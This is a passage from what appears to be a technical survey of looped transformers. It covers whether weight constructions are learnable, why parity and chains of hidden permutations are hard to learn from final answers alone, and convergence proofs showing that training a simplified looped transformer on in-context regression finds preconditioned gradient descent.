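The number of loops a program needs depends on its input. In the version of Dijkstra's algorithm that Back de Luca and Fountoulakis simulate, the search for the nearest unvisited node examines one node per loop. The algorithm repeats this search for each node, so a run on $n$ nodes takes on the order of $n^2$ loops, or about 4,000 for 64 nodes. An outer program checks a flag after each loop and stops the run when the flag turns on.

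Large-scale training usually uses a small, fixed number of loops. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, trained language models in which each layer runs twice before the next one begins, and compared them with two earlier looped models, Ouro, with four loops, and Huginn, with 32. Running a model $N$ times multiplies the compute needed for its initial training by about $N$, so developers have a strong incentive to keep the count low.

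A construction still works with a fixed number of loops if that number is large enough and any extra loops leave the answer unchanged. Giannou and colleagues end each program with a command that jumps to itself and leaves the memory unchanged. In the connectivity recursion, further doublings change nothing once $B$ covers every path. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis had to add flags to the version they tested to block writing after termination. With only two loops, however, the connectivity recursion covers only paths of up to four edges, whatever the weights.

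### One point in weight space

Even if an architecture meets every assumption, a construction gives a single setting of the weights, $\theta^*$. Training starts from different weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss. Whether it reaches $\theta^*$ depends on the loss between the starting weights and $\theta^*$, which the proof doesn't cover. The proof doesn't even establish that training would stay near $\theta^*$ if it started close by.

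Back de Luca and Fountoulakis tested this on a small part of their own construction, the layers that compute if-else. They measured the condition number of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss), which is the ratio of the steepest curvature to the shallowest. When this ratio is large, gradient descent must take tiny steps to stay stable in the steep directions, so it barely moves in the shallow ones. The condition number exceeded $10^{16}$ once $\Omega$ was above 50, far below the $\Omega = 10^5$ used in their tests. They also started training from the constructed weights plus random noise of size $10^{-7}$, and none of the optimizers they tried recovered the constructed weights.

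This is strong evidence against training recovering those particular weights, but weaker evidence against it learning the task. A huge condition number can come from directions in which the weights change but the function does not, and these would not stop training from finding a solution. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis caution that the result does not undermine neural networks' potential to solve such tasks. They suggest that trained networks that generalize well may use algorithms without conditional branches.

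### Building learnability into the claim

Wei, Chen and Ma (2021), in *Statistically Meaningful Approximation*, proposed a stronger standard for constructions. Ordinary approximation requires only that some network in a family $\mathcal{F}$ is close to the target function $G$. Their definition also requires that $\mathcal{F}$ can learn $G$ from $n$ examples. Specifically, there must be a training loss for which, with probability 0.99 over the examples, the network in $\mathcal{F}$ with the lowest average loss has an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on new inputs from the same distribution. This guarantee covers whichever network fits best, so training does not have to find the constructed weights. Fragile constructions tend to fail this standard because a family that can store arbitrary answers in very precise weights can also fit the examples without predicting new inputs well.

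To prove such results, Wei and colleagues use the all-layer margin, the size of the smallest change to the weights that makes the network's answer wrong. If some network in the family has a margin of at least $\gamma$ on nearly all inputs, and the absolute values of its $p$ weights sum to at most $\alpha$, then the number of examples needed is, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\frac{\alpha^2 \log p}{\gamma^2} + 1\right).$$

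If a construction has a single weight of $10^5$, $\alpha^2$ is at least $10^{10}$, so even with a generous margin of 1 the formula gives more than $10^{12}$ examples at 10% error. This is an upper bound, so fewer examples may suffice, but it gives little assurance that a practical number would.

Wei and colleagues then built transformers that do meet the standard. These simulate Turing machines, the usual abstract model of a computer, for up to $T$ steps. The number of examples needed grows polynomially with $\log T$ and with the sizes of the machine's alphabet and state set. The construction needs only about $\log\log T$ bits of precision, while earlier ones needed at least $\log T$. For a million steps, that is roughly 4 bits instead of 20, before constant factors.

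The definition deliberately sets optimization aside by assuming that training finds the best-fitting network. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their margin-based loss is computationally intractable to minimize. They bound the number of examples $m$ in the learnability claim at the start, but not the number of training steps $k$.

Another approach is to restrict the architecture to suit the algorithms. Many parallel algorithms move data between processors along routes that depend only on position. Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and colleagues (2024), in *Positional Attention*, therefore let the attention weights depend on position codes alone. They proved that such transformers remain as expressive as parallel models of computation, though they need extra depth that grows with the logarithm of the input length. They also analysed how many examples the models need to perform well on the training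 distribution, and how the size of the attention parameters affects that number. In experiments, the models did well outside the training distribution on tasks whose algorithms rely on position. The permutation walk is not naturally such a task, because the edge to fetch depends on the current node.

### What a construction can still rule out

Defenders of constructions can reply that they never claimed to describe what training finds. A construction shows that an architecture can perform a task, and one set of weights is enough to show this, even if those weights are strange.

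The reply is correct, but only for the model in the proof. Some assumptions concern the values of the weights, such as sharp attention or a large $\Omega$. A trained network of the same architecture could in principle have those values, so the construction shows that a solution exists for it. Blank tokens, adjacency heads, unlimited precision and a loop count chosen for each input change the model itself. Wei and colleagues give an example from recurrent networks, where a network of fixed width can simulate any Turing machine with infinite precision but not with finite precision. A proof that relies on infinite precision therefore doesn't show that a network running on a real computer can do the same.

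Constructions can also predict how resources must grow, and Merrill and Sabharwal tested one such prediction. They trained untied transformers of 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences of permutations of five objects, with the running product as the label at every position. For each depth, they recorded the longest prefix on which the best run reached 95% accuracy. The depth $d$ required for length $n$ closely followed $d = 4.8 \log_2 n - 15.8$ ($r^2 = 0.93$). Their construction for untied transformers needs $4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$ layers, which has nearly the same slope.

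The match covers the rate of growth but not the algorithm. By the fitted line, 24 layers handle about 310 positions, while the construction needs 41 layers for that length. The trained models therefore solved the task, at least to 95% accuracy, by some method that needs fewer layers. The experiment also didn't include looped models, so it doesn't show whether training finds a block that keeps working when it runs $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ times.

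## Why multi-step tasks are hard to learn from final answers alone

Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on running products with a label at every position, so the loss scored every intermediate result. If the loss scores only the last result, gradient descent may be unable in practice to learn a task that a small network can easily compute, because the gradient contains almost no information about the rule behind the labels. Theorists have worked this out most fully for parity.

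### Parity of a hidden subset

An input consists of $d$ random bits $x_1, \dots, x_d$, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. (In this section, $d$ is the number of input bits.) A subset $S$ of the positions, which stays the same for all examples and which the learner does not know, determines the label:

$$p_S(x) = \prod_{i \in S} x_i.$$

The label is $-1$ if an odd number of the bits in $S$ are $-1$, and $+1$ otherwise.

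Anyone who knows $S$ can compute the label in small steps. A loop can keep a running product that starts at $+1$ and, in loop $t$, multiply it by $x_t$ if $t$ is in $S$. For example, if $d = 8$, $S = \{2, 5, 7\}$ and the input is $(+1, -1, -1, +1, -1, +1, +1, -1)$, the product becomes $-1$ in loop 2, returns to $+1$ in loop 5 and stays there in loop 7, so the label is $+1$. A parallel version multiplies the bits of $S$ in pairs, then multiplies the results in pairs, and so on, which takes $\lceil \log_2 k \rceil$ rounds for $k$ bits.

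Parity doesn't need extreme weights either. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, restate a known network that computes the parity of the bits in $S$ with a single hidden layer of $|S| + 1$ ReLU neurons. The norm of all its weights together is at most $6|S|^{3/2}$, which is just under 1,000 for 30 bits.

The learner also needs little data. Each example is a linear equation modulo 2, in which the unknowns record which positions belong to $S$. When $d = 30$, a set of 40 random examples determines $S$ with a probability above 99.9%, and Gaussian elimination then finds it almost instantly. But elimination works by combining individual examples, whereas gradient descent uses only averages over examples.

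### Why the gradient carries almost no signal

Let $f_\theta$ be any differentiable model, for example a transformer looped $T$ times. With a squared loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_S(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[(f_\theta(x) - p_S(x))^2\big],$$

the gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_S(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x[f_\theta(x)\,\nabla f_\theta(x)] - \mathbb{E}_x[p_S(x)\,\nabla f_\theta(x)].$$

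The first part is the same for every $S$, so all the information about the hidden subset is in the second part, the correlation between $p_S$ and the partial derivatives of the model's output.

Different parities are uncorrelated. Since $x_i^2 = 1$, the product $p_S\,p_{S'}$ equals the parity on the positions that lie in exactly one of the two sets. If the sets differ, this is a product of at least one random sign, and its average is zero. There are $2^d$ parities, as many as there are inputs, so they form an orthonormal basis for the functions on $d$ bits. For any such function $g$, Parseval's identity then gives

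$$\sum_S \big(\mathbb{E}_x[p_S(x)\,g(x)]\big)^2 = \mathbb{E}_x[g(x)^2].$$

Applying this to each partial derivative of $f_\theta$ and adding up the results shows that

$$\frac{1}{2^d}\sum_S \big\|\mathbb{E}_x[p_S\,\nabla f_\theta]\big\|^2 = 2^{-d}\;\mathbb{E}_x\|\nabla f_\theta\|^2.$$

At every setting of the weights, the squared signal averaged over all subsets is therefore a fraction $2^{-d}$ of the mean squared norm of $\nabla f_\theta$. At some settings the signal is large for a particular $S$, but then less of the total is left for the other subsets.

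For $d = 30$ there are about 1.07 billion subsets, so the typical signal is $2^{-15}$, or 0.003%, of the size of the model's gradient. In practice, training estimates the correlation from a batch of $m$ examples, with a sampling error of about $1/\sqrt{m}$ of the gradient's size. With 1,000 examples, the error is about 1,000 times larger than the signal. It shrinks to about the size of the signal only when $m$ is about a billion.

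If the learner knows that $S$ has exactly three elements, only 4,060 subsets remain. Parseval's identity also limits the sum of the squared signals over these subsets, so the average squared signal is at most 1/4,060 of the total. The signal can then be as large as 1.6% of the gradient, and a few thousand examples are enough to reduce the sampling error to that size.

| Size of the hidden subset ($d = 30$) | Candidates | Upper limit on the typical signal, as a share of the gradient |
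|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 18% |
| 3 | 4,060 | 1.6% |
| 5 | 142,506 | 0.26% |
| 15 | 155,117,520 | 0.008% |
| Any | 1,073,741,824 | 0.003% |

A model trained only on final answers gets no partial credit for a nearly correct subset. If it multiplies 29 of the 30 relevant bits, it is right exactly half the time, the same as guessing.

### Counting queries

The statistical query framework, which Kearns introduced in 1998, turns this observation into a lower bound on learning time. The learner submits a function of an example and its label, and an oracle returns the function's average to within a tolerance $\tau$, so the learner never sees individual examples. Gradient descent on the population loss fits this framework because each gradient is such an average.

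Suppose the oracle replies with the $S$-independent part of the gradient whenever this is within $\tau$ of the true gradient. The reply then rules out only the subsets whose signal exceeds $\tau$. If the mean squared norm of $\nabla f_\theta$ is $G^2$, there are at most $G^2/\tau^2$ such subsets by Parseval's identity. With $G = 1$ and $\tau = 0.01$, each query rules out at most 10,000 subsets, so eliminating the 1.07 billion subsets of 30 bits takes more than 100,000 queries. The argument gives no barrier for three-element subsets, because there are only 4,060 of them and the same limit would allow one query to rule them all out.

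Shoshani and Shamir point out two weaknesses in this reasoning. The oracle may choose its errors adversarially, whereas the errors in real stochastic gradients are random. The bound is also a worst case over all parities, so each algorithm fails to learn some parity, but that parity may differ between algorithms.

### Training with and without labels for the steps

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, apply this kind of argument to training on a finite set of examples. Their hardness theorem has five conditions:

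- The size of the hidden subset is proportional to $d$, and the subset is random among those of that size.
- The model is differentiable, and the norm of its gradient grows at most polynomially with $d$.
- The model processes each example separately, without comparing examples.
- The training set is exponentially large in $d$.
- The algorithm makes at most polynomially many queries to a gradient oracle, which may err by an exponentially small amount in a direction that an adversary chooses.

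Any such algorithm ends with a mean squared error of at least $1 - e^{-\Omega(d)}$, on average over subsets and inputs. A model that always outputs 0 has an error of 1, so the trained model is hardly better.

The theorem requires so much data because different parities are correlated in a smaller sample, by about $1/\sqrt{m}$ for $m$ examples, which weakens the argument. A second version of the theorem handles polynomially many examples, but its guarantee is modest. In one comparison by Kim and Suzuki, a learner with more than about $d^{11+\epsilon}$ examples needs at least about $d^{\epsilon/4}$ queries. With $d = 64$ and $\epsilon = 1$, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that means $5 \times 10^{21}$ examples and only three queries. For realistic training sets, the evidence of hardness comes mostly from experiments.

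Kim and Suzuki's positive result adds labels for the intermediate steps. They arrange the $k$ hidden bits in a binary tree, where each node is the product of two earlier values, and the loss scores every node. Their one-layer transformer has a fixed feed-forward function that converts the average of two bits into their product, so training only has to find which two positions each node should attend to. With $d = 64$ and $k = 32$, the last node has 94 earlier positions and 4,371 possible pairs, while the direct problem has about $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ possible subsets.

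About $d^{2+\epsilon}$ examples and a single gradient step are provably enough, with high probability, if training feeds the correct earlier values into each step (teacher forcing). A second theorem covers training without teacher forcing, which takes $\log_2 k$ gradient steps, one for each level of the tree. The proof relies on several additions to the model, including a filter that sets later outputs to zero until the earlier levels work. Both results assume that the designer already knows a good decomposition and has built the two-bit product into the network.

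They trained a looped model, which applied one layer 31 times, on the final answer alone, using 100,000 examples with 64-bit inputs and 32 hidden bits. The loss stopped falling almost immediately, at the value for a model that always outputs 0, and the attention weights became nearly uniform. A transformer with several layers in place of the loop did no better. Scoring the intermediate values without teacher forcing reduced the error on those values, but the final answer never improved. The models with teacher forcing or the filter solved the task.

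*From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) replaces the adversarial oracle with a limit on memory. The learner is a simplified transformer with a constant number of layers, trained by ordinary stochastic gradient descent with a constant number of passes over the data. If its parameters and the rest of the training state hold fewer than roughly $dk$ bits, it can't store enough about past examples to work out the subset, and it needs $2^{\Omega(k)}$ examples to beat chance. When the training sequences include the running product after each hidden bit, a one-layer model can learn the task from $d$ examples, up to logarithmic factors.

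According to the proof, the intermediate steps help because they reduce the number of positions that matter at once. When $k > 1$, no single input bit correlates with the final answer. With the steps, each new value depends only on the previous value and one input bit, so that bit correlates with the next token given the current token. The gradient can therefore raise the attention on that bit's position.

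In experiments on 30 bits with a four-layer transformer, the number of examples needed to reach 100% validation accuracy grew exponentially with $k$ when training omitted the intermediate steps and linearly when it included them. The transformer has far more parameters than the theorem allows, so the exponential growth is evidence separate from the proof.

### One fixed function

The arguments so far apply to learning an unknown function from a large family. They don't establish that the parity of all $d$ bits is hard to learn, because that is a single known function, and a trivial algorithm could ignore the data and return a program that computes it. Any hardness result for a fixed function must therefore depend on the architecture and on how training starts.

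Shoshani and Shamir prove such a result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, random Gaussian initial weights and gradient descent with Gaussian noise added at each step. For any fixed parity, including full parity, the correlation between the network's output and the target stays below $e^{-|S|/18}$ unless the training time or another parameter is exponential in $|S|$. Their proof averages over the network's weights, while the earlier argument averaged over targets. For a neuron with random weights, the squared correlation between parity and the neuron's on-off pattern averages less than $6e^{-|S|/4}$, which is below $10^{-10}$ for 100 bits, so training amounts to a random walk.

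The theorem's constants are loose, so with noise of variance 1, a network just wide enough to represent the parity, and 1,000 training steps, its conditions first hold at about 1,700 bits. Some starting points can also avoid the problem. For example, a neuron that starts with equal weights on the bits of $S$ and zero weights elsewhere has a much larger correlation with the target. The proof doesn't cover transformers, including looped ones.

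Labels at every position also remove the problem. Suppose the label $y_j$ at position $j$ is the parity of the bits of $S$ among the first $j$ positions. Then $y_j = y_{j-1}\,x_j$ if $j$ belongs to $S$, and $y_j = y_{j-1}$ otherwise. Comparing two neighbouring labels reveals whether position $j$ is in the subset, so the learner can answer $d$ yes-or-no questions instead of choosing among $2^d$ subsets. Training on final answers for every length, as in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, supplies the same labels. The lower bounds for hidden parities therefore don't apply to looped models trained on prefix parity, which a later section examines.

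*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) compares training with intermediate steps to training on final answers alone, using the parity of all $n$ bits as the task. It analyses an idealized learner that fits the training data while keeping its weights small and its loss surface flat. With intermediate steps, each step involves only two bits, and the bound on the learner's error grows linearly with $n$. When the learner must compute the parity in a single pass, the bound has $n$ in the exponent.

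Both results are upper bounds on the error. The error can be small even when the bound is large, so the second result doesn't prove that learning from final answers fails. Neither result proves that gradient descent behaves like the idealized learner. The experiments with sums of small parities do suggest that learning from final answers is hard, though. The most complex functions that converged had terms involving five bits, and they took many times longer to converge than the simpler ones.

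### Sensitive functions and sharp minima

In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) attribute the difficulty of learning full parity to the shape of the loss surface around a solution. They use a function's average sensitivity, which is the number of input bits that would each change the output if flipped alone, averaged over inputs. For $n$ input bits, the average sensitivity is $n$ for parity, of order $\sqrt{n}$ for the majority function, which returns the more common bit, and 1 for a function that copies the first bit.

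Attention averages over positions, so in a long input of length $n$, a single bit normally has an effect of order $1/n$ on any other position. Layer normalization, which rescales each hidden vector to a standard size, can amplify small differences if the vector varies very little before rescaling. A transformer of fixed depth can compute parity only if this amplification or its weights grow with the input length. A small random change to the weights usually destroys the cancellation that makes the amplification possible, which removes most of the sensitivity to single bits.

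The main theorem applies to transformers whose width is more than 12 times their depth. If such a transformer computes parity exactly, even a tiny random change to its weights causes a mean squared change in output of about 1 on sufficiently long inputs, which is as bad as always predicting 0. Exact solutions are therefore isolated points surrounded by high loss.

The theorem is asymptotic and describes the loss surface, not the path that training takes. Training does sometimes reach these sharp solutions. In the 39 runs that converged on 25-bit parity, the loss fell at the same moment as the sharpness rose. For inputs of 4 to 30 bits, the sharpness of trained models rose steadily with length on parity but hardly changed on the functions with lower sensitivity.

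The theorem is even less conclusive for looped models because it holds the depth fixed while the input grows. A two-layer block that runs once per bit has 200 layers on a 100-bit input, so the theorem would require a width above 2,400. It also perturbs the layers independently, whereas a change to a shared block affects every loop identically. Hahn and Rofin note that letting the number of computation steps grow with the input length overcomes the limitation.

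The same measure predicts difficulty for other tasks. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) identifies multiplication, computing the median and graph reachability as tasks whose sensitivity also grows linearly with input length. However, as *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) notes, the prediction applies only to Boolean functions with uniformly distributed inputs, which excludes most of the data that people train transformers on.

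### How many tokens the answer depends on

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, propose a measure called the globality degree, which works for any distribution of tokens. A task's globality degree is the smallest number of input tokens that, together with how often each token occurs, carry a non-negligible amount of information about the answer. "Non-negligible" means that the mutual information shrinks no faster than an inverse polynomial in the input length. Hidden parity on $k$ uniformly random bits needs all $k$ tokens, apart from what the overall count reveals.

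Their main example is the cycle task. The input lists the edges of a graph that is either two cycles of length $n$ or one cycle of length $2n$, and the model must decide whether two marked vertices are connected. Any $n - 1$ edges have the same distribution in both cases, so the globality degree is at least $n$. The amount of training that GPT-2-style transformers needed grew roughly exponentially with $n$. A model with 10 million parameters failed from $n = 7$ onwards, even after 100,000 training steps with 512 fresh examples each.

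Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a standard transformer can efficiently learn to beat chance if and only if the globality degree stays constant as the input grows. They prove only that high globality causes failure, and only for one task. The input in that task describes $n$ successive matchings between three labels, $a$, $b$ and $c$, with the edges in fixed slots. Each matching permutes the labels, and the answer depends on the product of all $n$ permutations. The transformer has polynomial size, random Gaussian weights and position codes, and attention in both directions. Gradient descent on the population loss, with polynomially bounded settings, fails to do even slightly better than chance.

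This theorem is closer than the hidden-subset bounds to the tasks used in experiments on looped models, because the rule is fixed, the input contains every permutation, and the only difficulty is composing them. The proof depends on a symmetry. With random position codes, the untrained model is symmetric across groups of slots, so it is no more likely to combine the right ones than any others. Abbe and colleagues expect that causal masking or well-chosen position codes could make some tasks of higher globality learnable.

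A task with low globality can still be hard to learn in full. In the permutation walk on a single cycle of $N$ nodes, the answer is never the start node when $0 < H < N$. The start node alone therefore provides about $1/N$ nats of information about the answer, which is enough to give the task a constant globality degree. A model can do slightly better than chance by ruling out the start node, without following any edge.

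### Composing unknown maps

The same lack of partial credit occurs when a model has to learn a chain of unknown maps. Take $N$ symbols and $k$ hidden permutations $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_k$, which are the same in every example. Each input contains a start symbol $x$ and $k$ fresh random permutations $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_k$, and the label is

$$y = \pi_k\sigma_k \cdots \pi_2\sigma_2\,\pi_1\sigma_1(x).$$

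Suppose that a model has learned maps $\pi'_i$ that agree with the true ones on a fraction $a$ of the symbols. Let $e_i$ be the probability that the model's chain and the true chain are on the same symbol after $i$ rounds, with $e_0 = 1$. If they are on the same symbol, they stay together with probability $a$. If they are on different symbols, the next random permutation sends them to a random pair of different symbols, and the hidden maps then bring them together with probability $(1-a)/(N-1)$. Hence

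$$e_{i+1} = a\,e_i + \frac{1-a}{N-1}\,(1 - e_i).$$

Solving this recursion gives the model's accuracy after $k$ rounds:

$$e_k = \frac{1}{N} + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{N}\Big)\rho^k, \qquad \rho = \frac{aN - 1}{N - 1}.$$

The advantage over chance shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. For 16 symbols and maps that are half right, $\rho = 7/15$:

| Rounds $k$ | Accuracy with every map half right | Chance |
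|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 6.25% |
| 2 | 26.7% | 6.25% |
| 4 | 10.7% | 6.25% |
| 8 | 6.46% | 6.25% |
| 16 | 6.25% | 6.25% |

If the model's version of a single map is no better than a random guess, agreeing with the true map on one symbol in 16, then its $\rho$ is zero and the final answer doesn't reflect the other maps, even if the model has learned all of them perfectly. Training on only final answers therefore doesn't reward the model for learning one map before it knows the rest.

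*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) proves a statistical-query lower bound for one such task, which interleaves hidden permutations with permutations from the input. As with parity, an adversary can give the same uninformative reply to every query. Each query rules out at most about $2/\tau^2$ candidates, provided $\tau^2$ is well above a residual correlation that shrinks exponentially with $k$. If the learner makes too few queries, at least two very different functions remain consistent with every reply, and the learner has a substantial error on one of them.

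### What sharing weights changes

Sharing weights across loops does not remove this difficulty. The derivation for hidden parity holds for any differentiable $f_\theta$, including a looped transformer scored on its last output. A looped model has to learn the repeated multiplication step only once, but its shared weights still have to encode which of the $d$ positions belong to $S$, so there are still $2^d$ candidates.

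A looped model's gradient can grow exponentially with $T$, so it could violate the requirement in Kim and Suzuki's theorem that gradients be polynomially bounded. This growth wouldn't help the learner much, because the sampling error grows along with the signal, and the ratio between them still depends on the number of candidates and examples.

Weight sharing has its best chance of helping when all $k$ hidden maps are the same permutation $\pi$, because a looped model then needs to store only one map. The number of candidates falls from $(N!)^k$ to $N!$, which no longer grows with $k$ but is still about $2 \times 10^{13}$ for 16 symbols. The recursion for $e_i$ does not change, so with eight rounds and a shared map that is half right, the model still scores 6.46%, against 6.25% for chance. The final answer therefore provides almost no signal for improving a half-right map, even though one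 improvement would help in all eight rounds.

A result by Abbe and colleagues supports the same conclusion for tasks without hidden maps. They extend their theorem to transformers that write intermediate tokens to a scratchpad and read them back, when the loss doesn't score those tokens. The model applies the same weights at every scratchpad step and still fails to beat chance. The theorem doesn't formally cover looped transformers, whose intermediate results are hidden states rather than tokens, but it shows that reusing weights, even with extra memory and steps, isn't enough in general.

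Sharing weights across rounds can help once some examples reward a single step. In the composition task with one repeated map, a half-right map gets 50% accuracy on one-round examples, so the gradient from these examples is large, and the block can use what it learns from them in every later round. An untied transformer would have to learn the map again in each layer. Wu and colleagues trained on permutation walks of up to eight steps, and the shortest walks reward a correct look-up directly, which may be part of why their looped models could learn from final answers alone. *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists both parity and $k$-fold composition among the tasks for which theorists have proved that a curriculum, which orders examples from easy to hard, makes learning more efficient.

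## Proofs that training finds gradient descent and the power method

Parity and chains of hidden permutations are hard to learn from final answers because a half-right rule scores barely better than a guess. In linear regression, by contrast, a half-right rule already removes much of the error, so the gradient of the final-answer loss points towards a better one. Theorists have used this to prove that final-answer training brings simplified looped transformers to a known iterative algorithm. This section covers the proofs for regression and principal components, and the next covers graph connectivity, a discrete task.

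### In-context regression

Gatmiry and colleagues proved what they believe is the first convergence result in this setting for a network with more than one layer. Each prompt contains $m$ example pairs with $y_i = w^* \cdot x_i$ and a query $x_q$. (In this section, $m$ is the number of example pairs in a prompt, $d$ is the length of each $x_i$, and $S$ is a covariance matrix.) The inputs are Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma^*$, the hidden vector $w^*$ is Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma^{*-1}$, and the labels have no noise. Every prompt has a new $w^*$, so the model can't store it in its weights.

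The hidden state is a grid with one column per example. Column $j$ holds $x_j$ with its label below, and the last column holds $x_q$ with a zero below. The block is a single attention layer without a softmax or a feed-forward part. It scores columns $i$ and $j$ by $x_i^\top A x_j$, where $A$ is a trainable symmetric $d \times d$ matrix, and changes only the bottom row:

$$r_j \leftarrow r_j - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m r_i\, x_i^\top A\, x_j.$$

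After $t$ loops, the bottom entry of example $j$ is $y_j - w_t \cdot x_j$, the part of its label that the current estimate $w_t$ doesn't explain. The query's entry is $-w_t \cdot x_q$, which the model outputs with its sign reversed. The estimate starts at $w_0 = 0$ and follows

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{m} A \sum_{i=1}^m (y_i - w_t \cdot x_i)\, x_i.$$

This is gradient descent on the squared error over the examples, with $A$ as a preconditioner, a matrix that sets the step size in each direction.

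Suppose $d = 1$, $w^* = 3$, the examples are $(1, 3)$ and $(2, 6)$, and the query is 4, so the correct answer is 12. With $A = 0.3$, the first loop adds $0.3 \cdot (3 \cdot 1 + 6 \cdot 2)/2 = 2.25$ to the estimate of $w^*$, so the prediction is $4 \cdot 2.25 = 9$. The second loop gives 11.25 and the third 11.81. With $A = 1$, the step is too large for this prompt, and the first two predictions are 30 and −15.

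### The loss and its minimizer

Let $S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$ be the sample covariance of the prompt. Each loop multiplies the remaining error $w^* - w_t$ by $I - AS$. In the example, $S = 2.5$, so the factor is 0.25 for $A = 0.3$ and −1.5 for $A = 1$. For $T$ loops, Gatmiry and colleagues derive the population loss

$$\mathcal{L}(A) = \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{tr}\Big(\big(I - A^{1/2} S A^{1/2}\big)^{2T}\Big).$$

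The formula is exact when $\Sigma^* = I$ and $A$ is a multiple of the identity. For a general $A$, the derivation squares a matrix where it should multiply the matrix by its own transpose, which changes the loss by terms of order $1/m$.

If $S$ were equal to $\Sigma^*$ in every prompt, the choice $A = \Sigma^{*-1}$ would solve the task in one loop. In reality $S$ varies between prompts, and no fixed $A$ suits them all. The paper's first theorem shows that the best compromise is still close to $\Sigma^{*-1}$. If $m \geq 64\,T^2 d^4\, 16^T$, then the global minimizer satisfies

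$$(1-c)\,\Sigma^{*-1} \preceq A \preceq (1+c)\,\Sigma^{*-1}, \qquad c = 8\left(\frac{8Td^2}{\sqrt{m}}\right)^{1/(2T)}.$$

The model in this theorem also has a trainable vector $u$ that could mix the inputs into the bottom row. At the minimizer, $u$ is zero, so the optimal loop performs exactly $T$ steps of preconditioned gradient descent.

For $d = 5$, the condition on $m$ requires 640,000 examples per prompt with one loop, 41 million with two and about $10^{12}$ with five. At the smallest permitted $m$, $c = 4$, so the theorem only places $A$ between −3 and 5 times its target. Reducing $c$ to 0.1 for $d = 5$ and $T = 5$ would take about $10^{44}$ examples. The theorem therefore identifies the limit as $m$ grows but gives almost no information about prompts small enough for a computer to store.

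The factor $16^T$ comes from the method of proof. Gatmiry and colleagues expand the power of $I - A^{1/2}SA^{1/2}$ into terms with alternating signs and bound the error in each term separately. This discards the cancellation between terms that makes the true loss small.

### Gradient dominance

The minimizer theorem describes the lowest point of the loss, and a separate argument is necessary to show that training gets there. Gatmiry and colleagues give one for $\Sigma^* = I$ and $u = 0$. They prove that, as long as the loss is above a floor that shrinks with $m$,

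$$\|\nabla \mathcal{L}(A)\|^2 \geq \frac{1}{16}\,\mathcal{L}(A)^{(2T-1)/T}.$$

Conditions of this kind are called gradient dominance. They rule out suboptimal local minima and plateaus, because the gradient can be zero only where the loss is zero.

The case $d = 1$ with unlimited examples has a simple form. Then $S = 1$, $A$ is a number $a$, and the loss is $(1-a)^{2T}$. Its squared derivative is

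$$4T^2(1-a)^{4T-2} = 4T^2\,\mathcal{L}^{(2T-1)/T},$$

so the power in the theorem is exact. For $T = 1$ the power is 1, and for $T = 2$ it is 3/2. Gradient flow from $a = 0$ has a closed solution in both cases, where $\tau$ is the training time:

$$T = 1:\; \mathcal{L} = e^{-4\tau}, \qquad T = 2:\; \mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{(1+8\tau)^2}.$$

The loss falls exponentially with one loop but only like $1/\tau^2$ with two, because $(1-a)^4$ is much flatter than $(1-a)^2$ near its minimum. The table gives the training time needed to reach a given loss and the value of $a$ at that point. It also covers five loops, using the same equation.

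| Loss | $T = 1$: time, $a$ | $T = 2$: time, $a$ | $T = 5$: time, $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 1.2, 0.90 | 1.1, 0.68 | 0.5, 0.37 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 2.3, 0.99 | 12, 0.90 | 20, 0.60 |
| $10^{-8}$ | 4.6, 0.9999 | 1,250, 0.99 | 31,400, 0.84 |

The more loops there are, the less precisely a low loss determines the learned step. With five loops, the loss can fall to one ten-thousandth of its initial value while $a$ is still 40% below its optimum, because later loops correct the error that earlier ones leave.

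The general convergence theorem follows from gradient dominance in the same way. Under gradient flow, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared norm of the gradient, so

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\tau} \leq -\frac{1}{16}\,\mathcal{L}^{2-1/T},$$

and for $T \geq 2$ the loss is below $\xi$ once

$$\tau \geq \frac{16T}{T-1}\left(\frac{1}{\xi}\right)^{(T-1)/T}.$$

Gatmiry and colleagues give a different leading constant but the same power of $\xi$. In the limit of unlimited examples, the best constant in the dominance condition is $4T^2 d^{-(T-1)/T}$, which exceeds 1/16 unless $d$ is very large.

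The floor is the theorem's weak point. The proof requires $\xi \geq 16\,Td\,16^T/\sqrt{m}$ (the main text prints $4^T$ in the dominance condition, but the appendix uses $16^T$). For $d = 5$, $T = 5$ and $m = 10^{12}$, the floor is about 400, while a model that always outputs zero has a loss of 5. The theorem would need about $7 \times 10^{19}$ examples per prompt to guarantee that training reduces the loss to 0.05, or 1% of that baseline.

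### What the theorem leaves out and what the experiments found

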